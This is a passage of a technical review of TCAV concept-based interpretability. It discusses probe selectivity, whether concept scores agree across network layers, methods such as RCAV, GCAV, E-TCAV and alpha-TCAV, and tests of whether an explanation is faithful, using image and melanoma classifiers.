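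*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes selectivity as a measure. Its classifier reached 74.48% on arbitrary tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on arbitrary tags must come from the classifier alone. If a layer identifies each word clearly, arbitrary tags will be easy to learn from it, so low selectivity is partly due to the layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive rather than as proof that the property is missing.

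The arbitrary labels must depend on whatever shortcut the classifier might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gave all states at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and classifiers trained on the unshuffled labels did better than this control in all 50 cases.

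For photographs, the shortcut might be the kind of animal. An analyst testing "striped" could label each species "yes" or "no" at random, fit a classifier to some photographs of every species, and test it on others. Labelling each photograph at random instead would not test for the shortcut, because held-out accuracy would stay near 50% at any layer. If the classifier scored 95% on real stripes and 90% on the random species labels, it might be detecting stripes mainly by recognising zebras and tigers. A score of 55% on the random labels would make that explanation unlikely. The analyst could also check for the shortcut directly by testing the "striped" classifier on species that were not in the probe set.

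## Do concept scores agree from one layer to the next?

A concept can get a high TCAV score in one layer of a network and a low score in another, even when a linear classifier can read the concept accurately from both. Nicolson and colleagues, who studied this problem in most detail, found that scores from different layers usually agree in direction, but in 14% to 23% of cases a substantial minority of layers disagreed with the rest.

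### When two vectors have the same effect

Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations a₂ of a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

A step along v₁ in the earlier layer then produces exactly the same activations in the later layer as a step along v₂ there. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so the output is too. The earlier layer can also be the raw input.

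The section on weights gave their result that f must then be a linear function plus a constant plus a function that repeats along v₁. The proof starts by writing a₂ as f(a₁), which turns the definition into

f(a + v₁) − f(a) = v₂ for every a

The right-hand side is constant, so differentiating gives f′(a + v₁) = f′(a). The slope of f therefore repeats after each step along v₁. Nicolson and colleagues split this slope into its average over one step, a matrix M, and a remainder that averages zero. Integrating gives

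f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where g repeats exactly after each step. Substituting this back into the condition gives v₂ = Mv₁, so M cannot be zero.

A shorter proof also works when f isn't smooth. Let M be any matrix with Mv₁ = v₂, and let g(a) = f(a) − Ma. Then g(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ − Ma − v₂ = g(a).

A function that does not change along v₁ also counts as repeating, so f can be strongly non-linear in other directions. For example, if f(p, q) = p + q², a step of 1 in p raises f by 1 whatever q is. Two vectors can therefore be consistent if the layers between them act linearly on the concept direction. This seems more plausible than a wave whose period matches a concept vector, but ReLU units usually prevent it. The table shows what a step of +1 does to one ReLU unit for three photographs.

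| Value before the ReLU | Output | Output after the step | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit's entry in v₂ would have to equal 1, 0.5 and 0 at once. A smaller step doesn't help, because it still changes the unit's output for some photographs and not for others. The exceptions are units that stay active for every photograph, units that stay inactive for every photograph, and units whose input the step doesn't change. Sigmoid units have the same problem, since a step changes their output more in the middle of the curve than near the ends.

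Nicolson and colleagues tested how far real vectors are from consistency by measuring the distance between the two sides of the definition, using steps about 1% as long as the average activation vector. For "striped" in late layers of a ResNet-50, the ordinary concept vectors gave an error above zero. The researchers then used gradient descent to find the later-layer vector with the smallest possible error, which was lower than the concept vector's but still not zero. Vectors fitted to random pictures had a higher error than the concept vector, so the "striped" vectors in the two layers have something in common but are not equivalent.

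The researchers speculate that vectors in different layers represent different components of a concept. As qualitative evidence, they used DeepDream, a method that alters an image until its activations point strongly along a chosen vector. For "car", the images from earlier layers contained boxy shapes, and those from later layers contained recognisable parts of cars.

### How often the scores disagree

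Nicolson and colleagues built a set of artificial images, called Elements, in which the right answer is known. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, brightness, size and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". This makes 69 classes, and an image can belong to several.

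A network cannot identify all these classes without using colour, shape and texture. It must also detect which properties belong to the same object, because an image with a striped square and a solid triangle contains no striped triangle. The researchers trained a small six-layer convolutional network, which reached 99.98% accuracy on held-out images from the standard version of the dataset. They could therefore assume that it used the concepts in roughly the way the class names imply.

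For each concept and class, they then calculated a layer consistency score:

consistency = |2p − 1|

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average score of random vectors. The measure is meant for scores that differ significantly from those of random vectors. With eight layers, it is 1 if all eight fall on the same side, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

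| | Elements | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with consistency 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with consistency 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |

The ResNet-50 figures come from eight late layers, 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes. If each layer were equally likely to land above or below the random average, independently of the others, the mean consistency would be about 0.27, so the measured agreement is far better than chance. Some of this agreement is unsurprising. Each ResNet block adds a correction to the previous block's output, so neighbouring layers share much of their content.

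The measure also doesn't account for the size of the scores. If the random average is 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement, but scores of 0.48 and 0.52 count as disagreement if both are significant.

The clearest contradiction concerned the concept "cross" and the class "solid red squares" in the standard version of Elements, which has more shapes and colours. Judging by the TCAV scores, crosses made the class more likely in one layer and less likely in the next. Linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer tested, so difficulty detecting the concept does not explain the contradiction.

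Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network's sensitivity to "cross" is hard to determine from these scores. However, the dataset's design suggests that the positive score in the earlier layer is the misleading one. For another class, they expect any concept outside the class name to lower the score or have no significant effect, and the same reasoning applies here. The vector in the earlier layer may partly represent something that crosses and squares share, such as straight edges, though they did not test this.

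The ResNet-50's concept scores also differed between layers, but less severely. Classifiers detected "striped" with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. The TCAV scores in the last of these layers suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, whereas the scores in earlier layers suggested that the network was not sensitive to stripes for these classes.

### Earlier results from RCAV

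Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) argued in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that a score from one layer can represent the whole network only if its sign is the same in other layers. Their method, RCAV, moves the activations a fixed distance along the concept vector and counts how often the class probability rises, so it doesn't rely on a gradient. In GoogLeNet, the score had the same sign across the tested layers for six of seven concepts.

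The size of the effect was less stable and grew steadily towards the output. Pfau and colleagues explain that the part of the network above the tested layer becomes closer to linear as fewer layers remain. If that part were fully linear, a step along a fixed vector would have the same effect for every picture, so the share of pictures with a positive effect would have to be 0 or 1. A concept's score may therefore rise from 0.6 to 0.9 between two layers because fewer non-linear steps remain above the second layer, even if the concept has not become more important.

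They also checked the scores at individual layers against a direct measurement. They trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue in which cancerous tissue had higher contrast, then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. At each of four layers, RCAV correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast in 83–92% of pairs. TCAV's sensitivities were right for only 45% of pairs at the earliest layer and 70% at the latest.

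On a second dataset, pictures of clothing with added textures, RCAV captured the effect of texture in only two layers. Pfau and colleagues attribute its failure in the other layers to the lack of a common direction, since changing the texture moved the activations differently for different pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, because RCAV still worked well in one layer of the tissue network where the best single direction captured only 37% of the change, while in three of the layers where RCAV failed, it captured 40–44%.

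### When every layer gives the same wrong answer

Agreement between layers does not guarantee faithfulness. In the Elements example from the first section, "red" got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles" in several layers, although the network probably did not use colour for that class. Testing more layers would have made the wrong conclusion look more secure.

Nicolson and colleagues call the cause entanglement. A vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if examples of the second also lie further along the vector than examples without it. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle":

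| Training images | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" | High scores for "striped triangles" |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination equally likely | no positive association | stripes, triangle |
| Only triangles can be red | small and positive | stripes, triangle, red |
| Red and triangle always occur together | close to that of "red" with itself | not reported |

The error appears in more than one layer partly because the probe images contain only combinations that occur in the dataset. In the second version, every red object in the probe images is a triangle, so the average red image differs from the average random image in shape as well as colour, even in the pixels. Choosing another layer, including the input, does not correct the probe set. An analyst could add red squares to it, but the network would not have been trained on any.

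Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue", often pointed in partly opposite directions. The "red" vector therefore also represents the absence of blue and green. This effect was weaker in the version with six colours.

In a more realistic case, the melanoma network from the first section, the TCAV scores for many medical concepts were consistent across layers, and they were high for irregular features, as a doctor would expect. The scores were similar whether the negative images were random or expert-labelled, although the classifiers trained with random images were inaccurate. With the expert labels, the vectors for opposites such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" were often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because they were trained with the same negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded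 that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores, even though the scores were consistent and medically plausible.

Statistical significance in every layer is also not enough to show that a network uses a concept. Pfau and colleagues tested colours on the ImageNet class "apron" and textures on "great white shark", which they chose because the pairs seemed unrelated. TCAV's t-test found a significant effect in every layer tested. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels in the probe set, refits the concept vector many times and compares the real score with the resulting scores. When they used this test with RCAV's scores and corrected for the number of tests, they found no significant effects. GoogLeNet may use some of these concepts, but it is unlikely to use all of them.

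### Separating sampling noise from real differences

Scores can also differ between layers because each fit uses a random batch of photographs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* measures this noise within a layer. Its main theorem keeps the concept examples fixed and lets the number N of random examples grow. For penalised logistic regression, and under mild conditions on the activations,

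√N (v_N − v_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

where v_N is the fitted vector, v_∞ is the vector it approaches, and Σ is a fixed covariance matrix. The variance of the vector therefore shrinks roughly as 1/N, so ten times as many random examples give about a tenth of the variance. Experiments on images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text showed roughly the same pattern.

As the first section noted, TCAV scores can stay noisy even when the concept vector is precise. More random examples make the vector more precise, but they do not stabilise the sign of a sensitivity whose true value is zero. Suppose 40% of zebra photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that its sign depends on the batch of random examples, and all these signs flip together. If the other photographs contribute 0.3 to the score, the score jumps between 0.3 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging the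 scores from s independent runs divides their variance by s. For a stable score, the study therefore recommends splitting a fixed supply of random examples into several batches instead of using them all in one fit.

The amount of noise differs greatly between networks. The study fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance of the scores. For linear support vector machines with 300 random examples, these curves imply the following standard deviations for a single run:

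| Network and layer | Concept | Standard deviation of the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Census network, input projection | female | 0.27 |
| Census network, input projection | male | 0.29 |
| Census network, first hidden layer | female | 0.24 |
| Census network, first hidden layer | male | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50, second stage | three textures | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, third stage | three textures | 0.07 |

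In the census network, scores for "female" were steadier in the hidden layer, while scores for "male" were steadier at the input projection. The vectors varied more at the input projection, with a total variance of 0.61 for "female" compared with 0.31 in the hidden layer. This is the closest the study comes to comparing the input with a hidden layer, but the projection has learned weights, so the result does not apply directly to the raw columns.

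With errors of this size, noise can easily look like disagreement between layers. Suppose one run gives "female" a score of 0.7 at the input projection and 0.5 in the hidden layer. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of √(0.27² + 0.24²), or about 0.36, so it could easily be noise. If the scores were averages over 30 runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.07, and the difference would be about three standard errors.

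In the ResNet-50, sampling noise would not explain a difference of several tenths between layers, even if each score came from a single run. Nicolson and colleagues also fitted 30 vectors per concept, so the random batches probably explain little of the disagreement they found.

Repeated runs remove only the noise from the random examples. The concept examples stay the same, so a set of red objects that are all triangles produces the same error in every run. According to the study, even a larger set of concept examples can represent the concept badly.

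### Merging the layers into one vector

Another response is to build a vector for which the layers agree. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose a global concept activation vector that combines the concept vectors from all the chosen layers. The method has four steps:

1. Each layer gets its own autoencoder, a small network that compresses the layer's concept vectors and reconstructs them. The compressed vectors all have the same length, usually 4,096 numbers, even though the layers differ in size.
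2. A second network adjusts the compressed vectors. Training makes vectors for the same concept in different layers more alike, and makes them less like vectors fitted to random pictures.
3. A third network uses attention, the weighting mechanism in transformers, to combine the adjusted vectors, and averages the result into one global vector.
4. Each layer's autoencoder converts the global vector back into a vector for that layer, which the analyst uses to compute an ordinary TCAV score.

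The third step minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

loss = 3 × (variance of the TCAV scores across layers) + 1 × (1 − cosine similarity between the new vector and the layer's own adjusted vector)

The first term rewards agreement, while the second keeps the new vector close to what each layer originally contained. The table shows results for the class "zebra". The spread is the standard deviation of the scores across layers.

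| Network and concept | Mean score, before → after | Spread, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, striped | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.185 → 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet, dotted | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.218 → 0.019 |
| GoogLeNet, zigzagged | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.232 → 0.027 |
| MobileNetV2, striped | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.145 → 0.017 |
| ResNet50V2, striped | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.073 → 0.050 |

The spread fell in every case, by a large factor in GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2. The merged vector was also harder to manipulate. When He and colleagues altered the "dotted" pictures to make their activations in one GoogLeNet layer resemble those for "striped", the ordinary TCAV score for "dotted" in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score computed with the merged vector rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

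The smaller spread is weak evidence that the scores are more accurate, because the training procedure directly minimises it. When He and colleagues left out the fusion step, the spread for "striped" in GoogLeNet was 0.220, higher than with ordinary TCAV. It is also easy to make scores agree across layers without any information about the concept. If an analyst used the average gradient of the zebra score as the vector in each layer, the average sensitivity would be positive in every layer where that gradient is not zero, whatever the vector was called.

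The similarity term guards against this, but its weight affects the scores. With no such term in either training stage, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, so they agreed almost perfectly but indicated that the concept has no effect. With the standard settings, "striped" had a mean score of 0.70 in GoogLeNet. Giving the two terms of the loss equal weight raised it to 0.84, and changing the weights in the alignment step lowered it to 0.51. The spread was also much larger in both variants than with the standard settings, at 0.172 and 0.143 respectively. The network and the photographs were the same throughout, so an analyst would need outside evidence to tell whether stripes have a strong effect or almost none.

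The concept "zigzagged" raises the same difficulty. He and colleagues consider it irrelevant and think some layers score it too highly, so they regard its lower score as an improvement. But Pfau and colleagues had pointed out that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras. If it does, and only some layers represent zigzags in a way that affects the output, merging the layers would hide a real effect.

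In BlueDot's network, the second layer has no linear direction for "country", but the layers on either side do. A merged vector would still assign a "country" direction to the second layer, and similar scores in all three layers would hide this difference.

### A defect, or answers to different questions?

He and colleagues treat disagreement between layers as a defect in TCAV. An analyst usually wants to know whether stripes matter to the network, not whether they matter at its 30th layer, and scores that conflict between layers don't answer that question. Some disagreements clearly fit this view, such as the sign change that classifier-normal vectors can produce across an affine layer.

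Nicolson and colleagues argue instead that TCAV scores can vary because each layer tests a different version of the concept. Each sensitivity is exact for one vector in one layer, so two sensitivities can have opposite signs without either being wrong. An analyst who treats both as measures of sensitivity to stripes in general is making a mistake.

Their melanoma experiments provide evidence that the version of a concept a vector represents changes with depth. For "dark corners" (images with black corners around a circular view of the skin), the vectors in earlier layers put most of their weight on the corners of the image. In later layers this pattern was weaker, and classifiers detected the concept less accurately. A step along a later layer's vector is therefore a less precise test of dark corners.

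Disagreement can also be a clue to how the network uses a concept. Pfau and colleagues suggest that signs may differ between layers when a concept does not simply push the output up or down. XOR is an extreme case. In the random-search network described earlier, the TCAV score for "x₁ is on" was ½ at the input and 1 in the hidden layer, and only the individual sensitivities at the input showed that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

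Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors in several layers and examining the scores together, whereas He and colleagues would replace the separate scores with a merged one. Keeping the scores separate preserves more information, and simple checks can narrow down the cause of some disagreements. Repeated runs show whether a difference exceeds the sampling noise. Refitting with mean-difference vectors removes any sign change that comes only from fitting a classifier before and after an affine step. If the difference remains, changing the concept in the input, as Pfau and colleagues did with contrast, can show which layer's score better predicts the network's response.

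Without such a test, we may have no good reason to prefer either layer. In the melanoma network, the concept "ruler" (a ruler visible in the photograph) had a positive influence on the melanoma prediction in one layer and a negative influence in a later one. The classifiers' accuracy in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, and Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether rulers affected the diagnosis.

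## Is the last hidden layer the best place to explain?

When layers give different explanations, the penultimate layer looks like a natural choice. Concepts are often easy to read from its activations, which are computed with nearly all the learned weights. In the preprint *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) propose it as the default layer and as a substitute for the layers just below it. They also prove that the TCAV score at this layer can usually take only two values.

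### Every input gets the same sensitivity

In many classifiers, the raw score for a class is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations a, plus a constant:

h(a) = w·a + b

The gradient of this score is w, whatever the activations are. The concept sensitivity of an input x is therefore

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v = w·v

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the input, so the sensitivity is positive for all zebra photographs or for none. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise.

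Suppose the zebra score is 2a₁ − a₂. Three invented concept vectors, each of length 1, give these results:

| Concept | Vector | Sensitivity for every photograph | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Grassy background | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Dotted | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

A photograph with activations (3, 1) has a zebra score of 5, and one with activations (0, 4) has a score of −4, but both have a sensitivity of 0.4 to stripes. Sensitivity at this layer therefore can't show whether stripes matter more for one zebra than for another. The TCAV score also doesn't show that a step towards "grassy background" has five times the effect of an equal step towards "striped". The number w·v is better to report because it gives both the sign and the size of the effect. It is also exact for steps of any length, because the zebra score is linear. For example, three units along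 the striped direction raise the score by 1.2.

The proof applies to raw class scores. The probability of "zebra" also depends on the scores of the other classes, so with three or more classes, its sensitivity to a concept can vary between photographs and even change sign.

With a mean-difference vector, w·v is the average class score of the concept examples minus the average class score of the other examples, as in the small XOR network. An analyst could get the same number by running the probe photographs through the network and comparing their zebra scores, without looking at any hidden layer.

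This weakens one of the checks in *E-TCAV*. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to tell blond from non-blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which about 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie. They expected a network to learn neckties as a shortcut, and the concept "necktie" got a score of 1.000 for the class "not blond". But people with ties are rarely blond there, so an accurate classifier that used only hair would also give them a higher average "not blond" score. At the penultimate layer, the mean-difference vector would give "necktie" a score of 1 whether or not the network used neckties.

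### The argument for using it as a default

Testing the penultimate layer takes little computation. Ordinary TCAV runs every photograph in the class through the network and computes a gradient for each, but in this layer a single product w·v is enough. This cut the running time by 13–32% in the layers that Aslam and colleagues timed.

Their main argument is that nearby layers give similar scores anyway. To measure this, they imagine a threshold above which an analyst would count a concept as important. Two layers agree if their scores are both above the threshold or both below it. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 disagree only for thresholds between those values, which make up 30% of the range from 0 to 1, so their agreement is 0.7. In general,

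agreement = 1 − |difference between the two TCAV scores|

averaged over the concepts. Unlike the consistency score that Nicolson and colleagues used, this measure takes the size of the difference into account. It also compares each layer only with the penultimate one, not with every other layer.

The experiments tested three image networks, Inception v3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on each of four datasets: CelebA, photographs of skin lesions, synthetic pictures of shapes, and ImageNet. A fourth network, the language model RoBERTa, classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. In total, the experiments covered 28 concepts and 50 concept-class pairs, generally with 30 concept vectors per concept.

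Aslam and colleagues report that agreement is "predominantly" above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one. They therefore recommend fitting mean-difference vectors at the penultimate layer whenever the layer of interest is among the last five. Mean-difference vectors also gave scores that varied less than those from the classifier-normal vectors of a support vector machine in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. For Inception v3 on skin lesions, the average standard deviation was 0.123 with mean-difference vectors and 0.251 with classifier-normal vectors.

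### What the agreement table contains

For the image networks, "predominantly" is a fair description. With mean-difference vectors, 38 of the 48 agreement values for the four nearest layers exceed 0.75, and so do 7 of the 12 for the fifth. But agreement falls below 0.25 in three cases. One is Inception v3 on the synthetic shapes, where it drops to 0.237 at the fourth layer back. The table shows the other two, with layers counted backwards from the output.

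| Tested layer | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, mean-difference | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, classifier-normal | DenseNet-121 on CelebA, mean-difference | DenseNet-121 on CelebA, classifier-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.200 | 0.515 |
| Second | 0.662 | 0.932 | 0.999 | 0.711 |
| Third | 0.631 | 0.795 | 0.964 | 0.844 |
| Fourth | 0.352 | 0.540 | 0.529 | 0.755 |
| Fifth | 0.244 | 0.443 | 1.000 | 0.788 |

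If the penultimate layer's score is 0 or 1, agreement below 0.5 means the other layer's score is on the opposite side of 0.5. An agreement of 0.244 means the two scores differ by 0.756 on average. An analyst who used the penultimate layer in place of the other ResNet-50 layer would usually reach the opposite conclusion about stripes, the only concept in the ImageNet test.

For DenseNet-121, agreement is lowest in the layer closest to the output, which contradicts the idea that agreement fades gradually with distance. The scores for "necktie" and "not blond" were 1.000 in both layers. The low average must therefore come mainly from a second set of CelebA networks, which classified gender. Their scores for concepts such as "moustache" and "lipstick" seem to have reversed almost completely. The network's design probably explains the low agreement. Each layer in DenseNet's last block adds 32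 channels to those from earlier layers, and the penultimate layer averages all 1,024. A vector fitted to the newest 32 covers only a small part of what determines the class score, and that part can push the score in the opposite direction from the whole.

Some of the high values come from easy cases. In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, agreement on CelebA was 1.000 at every layer tested. Baldness, moustaches and lipstick are so closely tied to the gender labels that almost any sensible vector gives a score near 0 or 1. RoBERTa also reached 1.000 in all five layers with mean-difference vectors, compared with 0.44–0.70 for classifier-normal vectors. However, two of its three concepts were "insult" and "obscene", which are close to the definition of a toxic comment.

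On ImageNet, the advantage of mean-difference vectors disappears. Classifier-normal vectors agreed better in 9 of the 15 comparisons, and their average agreement was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for mean-difference vectors. Aslam and colleagues suggest that mean-difference vectors may represent the concept less well when the classification problem is complex, and they recommend a support vector machine for such cases. But agreement doesn't show which vector represents stripes better, and choosing the vector type by how well the layers agree makes the agreement less useful as evidence. Even with the support vector machine, the two most distant layers of ResNet-50 reached agreement values of only 0.540 and 0.443.

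### Why agreement is nearly perfect just before pooling

In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, only average pooling separates the nearest tested layer from the penultimate one. Pooling averages each channel's activations across positions in the picture, which is an affine operation. Aslam and colleagues do not connect this with the high agreement at that layer, but the connection follows from the earlier proof that mean-difference sensitivities stay the same across an affine layer.

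Suppose a channel has two positions, and its average activations are (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. The mean-difference vector is then (2, 0). After average pooling, the averages are 2 and 1, so the vector is 1. If the output weight on the pooled channel is 4, the gradient before pooling is (2, 2), and the sensitivity is 4 both before and after pooling.

With the same probe examples, agreement across the pooling step must therefore be exactly 1, whatever the network has learned. The reported value is 1.000 in six of the eight cases. The other two values, 0.963 and 0.955, come from the synthetic pictures and could arise if the vectors for the two layers used different random examples. Of the other 40 values in the four nearest layers, 30 exceed 0.75.

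Classifier-normal vectors have no such guarantee. For Inception v3 on CelebA, their agreement across the pooling step was only 0.420. The score for "necktie" and "not blond" was 1.000 after pooling but averaged 0.533 before it, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Everything above this earlier layer is also affine, so the collapse applies there too, and each fit must give 0 or 1. The average of 0.533 over 30 fits therefore comes from 16 ones and 14 zeros, not from moderate individual scores.

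### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

Schnoor and colleagues designed α-TCAV for sensitivities whose sign is this uncertain. Their model considers one photograph and treats its sensitivity S as an estimate that varies with the probe examples. If the true sensitivity is μ and the vector comes from N examples, then

S ~ Normal(μ, σ²/N)

where σ measures the noise per example. The chance of a positive vote is Φ(√N μ/σ), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1 and μ is 0.1, this chance is 84% with 100 examples and almost 100% with 10,000. If μ is 0, it is 50% with any number of examples. The variance of the vote then stays at 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

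At most hidden layers, photographs with clearly positive or negative sensitivities keep the class's TCAV score stable. At the penultimate layer, all photographs have the same sensitivity, so its sign changes for all of them at once and the TCAV score jumps between 0 and 1.

As the section on weights explained, α-TCAV replaces the vote with Φ(αS). The choice of α depends on the standard error τ of the sensitivity, which the method calculates from the photograph's gradient g and the covariance matrix Σ of the concept vector:

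τ² = gᵀΣg

One option is α = 1/τ. Under the normal model, and with no prior preference for either sign, Φ(S/τ) is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If S is 0.4 and τ is 0.5, this probability is Φ(0.8), or about 0.79, whereas ordinary TCAV would count the example as 1.

The other option imitates the usual practice of dividing the probe examples into s batches and averaging the scores. It uses α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), which is 0.66 in the example with five batches. Under the model, the resulting score has the same expected value as the batch average, and its variance is never larger. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third lower.

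This result challenges the advice in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* to split the random examples into several runs. Schnoor and colleagues point out that smaller batches make each vector noisier and pull the average score towards one half, so they recommend fitting one vector to all the examples and smoothing the votes instead. The earlier advice was for the ordinary yes-or-no score, for which averaging does help. The earlier study also found that mean-difference vectors were the most stable for a given amount of computing time, at least on census data, and Schnoor and colleagues used such vectors in their experiments.

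Those experiments covered ten attributes and ten species from a collection of bird photographs. The network was a ResNet-18 with a non-linear classifier on top, so the sensitivities could vary between photographs. The researchers refitted the vectors 250 times in each setting, using 40, 160 or 400 probe examples. Ordinary TCAV always varied the most, and the version that imitates batches varied the least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how much confidence a score indicates.

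A smoother score can still come from a misleading vector. Schnoor and colleagues compared two vectors, one fitted to all the birds pooled together and one that gave each species equal weight. The share of photographs with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. For example, if most red-billed birds in a probe set belong to one species, the pooled vector may also represent that species' plumage.

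The probability version doesn't remove all the noise either. When the true sensitivity is zero, its value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12 however many examples the analyst uses. It also doesn't measure importance, because with enough examples a tiny positive sensitivity scores close to 1. At the penultimate layer, S and τ are the same for every photograph, so α-TCAV can show how certain the sign is but not how the zebra photographs differ.

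### Checking a class decision

The last hidden layer has an advantage for explaining the final decision. Only a linear step separates it from the class scores, so w·v gives the exact effect of a step along v on a class's score. An analyst can also compare two classes by taking the dot product of v with the difference between their weight vectors. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score by 0.4 and the tiger score by 0.9, it favours "tiger", even though the TCAV score for "zebra" is 1.

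Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, made an earlier case for this layer. Their method needs no labelled probe set. It finds recurring patterns in the activations and describes each photograph as a sum of these patterns in different amounts:

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_k v_k

Here v_i is the vector for pattern i, and u_i is the amount of that pattern in the photograph. At the penultimate layer, pattern i contributes u_i(w·v_i) to the class score, independently of the other patterns. Removing the patterns with the largest contributions first therefore lowers the score as fast as possible.

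Fel and colleagues prove that four methods of ranking concepts achieve the best possible results at this layer on three tests of this kind. One of them, Gradient Input, multiplies each amount by its gradient. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept explanations, uses this method partly because of the proof. In a ResNet-50, the test results of the eight methods compared also improved towards the last block. However, the proof only covers the ranking of a given set of concepts. If a vector mixes redness with triangles, the ranking would give the exact effect of the mixture but wouldn't separate the two.

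### Finding where a concept forms

The penultimate layer can't show where in the network a concept forms, because it contains only the final result. Aslam and colleagues limit their method to the final block because agreement with the penultimate layer declines in earlier layers. In ResNet-50, the scores for stripes go from full agreement to 0.244 over five layers. An analyst studying the network's internal steps would want to examine this change, but using the penultimate score for all five layers would hide it.

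Concepts may also merge near the output. *CRAFT* (2022) describes a common view that activations from the same class move closer together so that a linear output can separate the classes, and that this blends different concepts. When a concept from a late layer is hard to understand, the method divides it into smaller concepts using activations from an earlier layer. Sanghavi's outlines are another reason to look at earlier layers, since they were easiest to read in the middle of a vision transformer and faded towards the end.

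Explanations at middle layers still need the earlier comparisons with the raw input and an untrained network. TCAV scores may also differ between two layers only because the layers' vectors represent different versions of the concept.

### Comparing single inputs

A sensitivity that is the same for every photograph is useless for comparing photographs, but the contributions u_i(w·v_i) vary. Suppose two patterns have effects of 3 and 1 per unit. If a photograph contains 0.5 units of the first pattern and 2 of the second, their contributions are 1.5 and 2, so the second matters more. If another photograph contains 2 units of the first and 0.5 of the second, the contributions are 6 and 0.5, so the first matters more.

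Fel and colleagues used such contributions to group photographs by the pattern that mattered most. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel mattered most in about 90% of the photographs. When the most important pattern was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. They also used the method to suggest that the network had mistaken an orange for a lemon because the two share a peel texture.

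Fel and colleagues prefer a version in which the amounts are never negative, so a pattern that raises the lemon score in one photograph can't lower it in another, whatever else the photographs contain. In the XOR network, the sensitivities at the input showed that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂, but those in the last hidden layer didn't. To detect such an interaction from sensitivities, an analyst needs a layer with at least one non-linear step above it.

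## Which tests show whether a layer's explanation is faithful?

When two layers' scores conflict, the analyst needs other evidence to choose between them. Classifier accuracy, statistical significance and agreement with other layers can all be high even when an explanation is wrong. Researchers get better evidence by building or altering a network so that they know in advance what a faithful explanation should contain.

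### Classifiers trained to detect one concept

One test is to train a network to detect a single concept and then check whether the explanation picks out that concept. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this with skin photographs. Their concepts were the seven items on a checklist doctors use to judge moles, including "pigment network", "pigmentation" and "vascular structures".

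Such a classifier may learn a different concept that usually accompanies the intended one. The first attempt failed for this reason. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the quarter of photographs with the highest predicted values for "blue-whitish veil" from the quarter with the lowest. Few of the photographs show a veil, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but they differed by 1.22 in vascular structures. TCAV still ranked veil first, but this result was circular because the researchers had used the same faulty labels to choose TCAV's concept examples.

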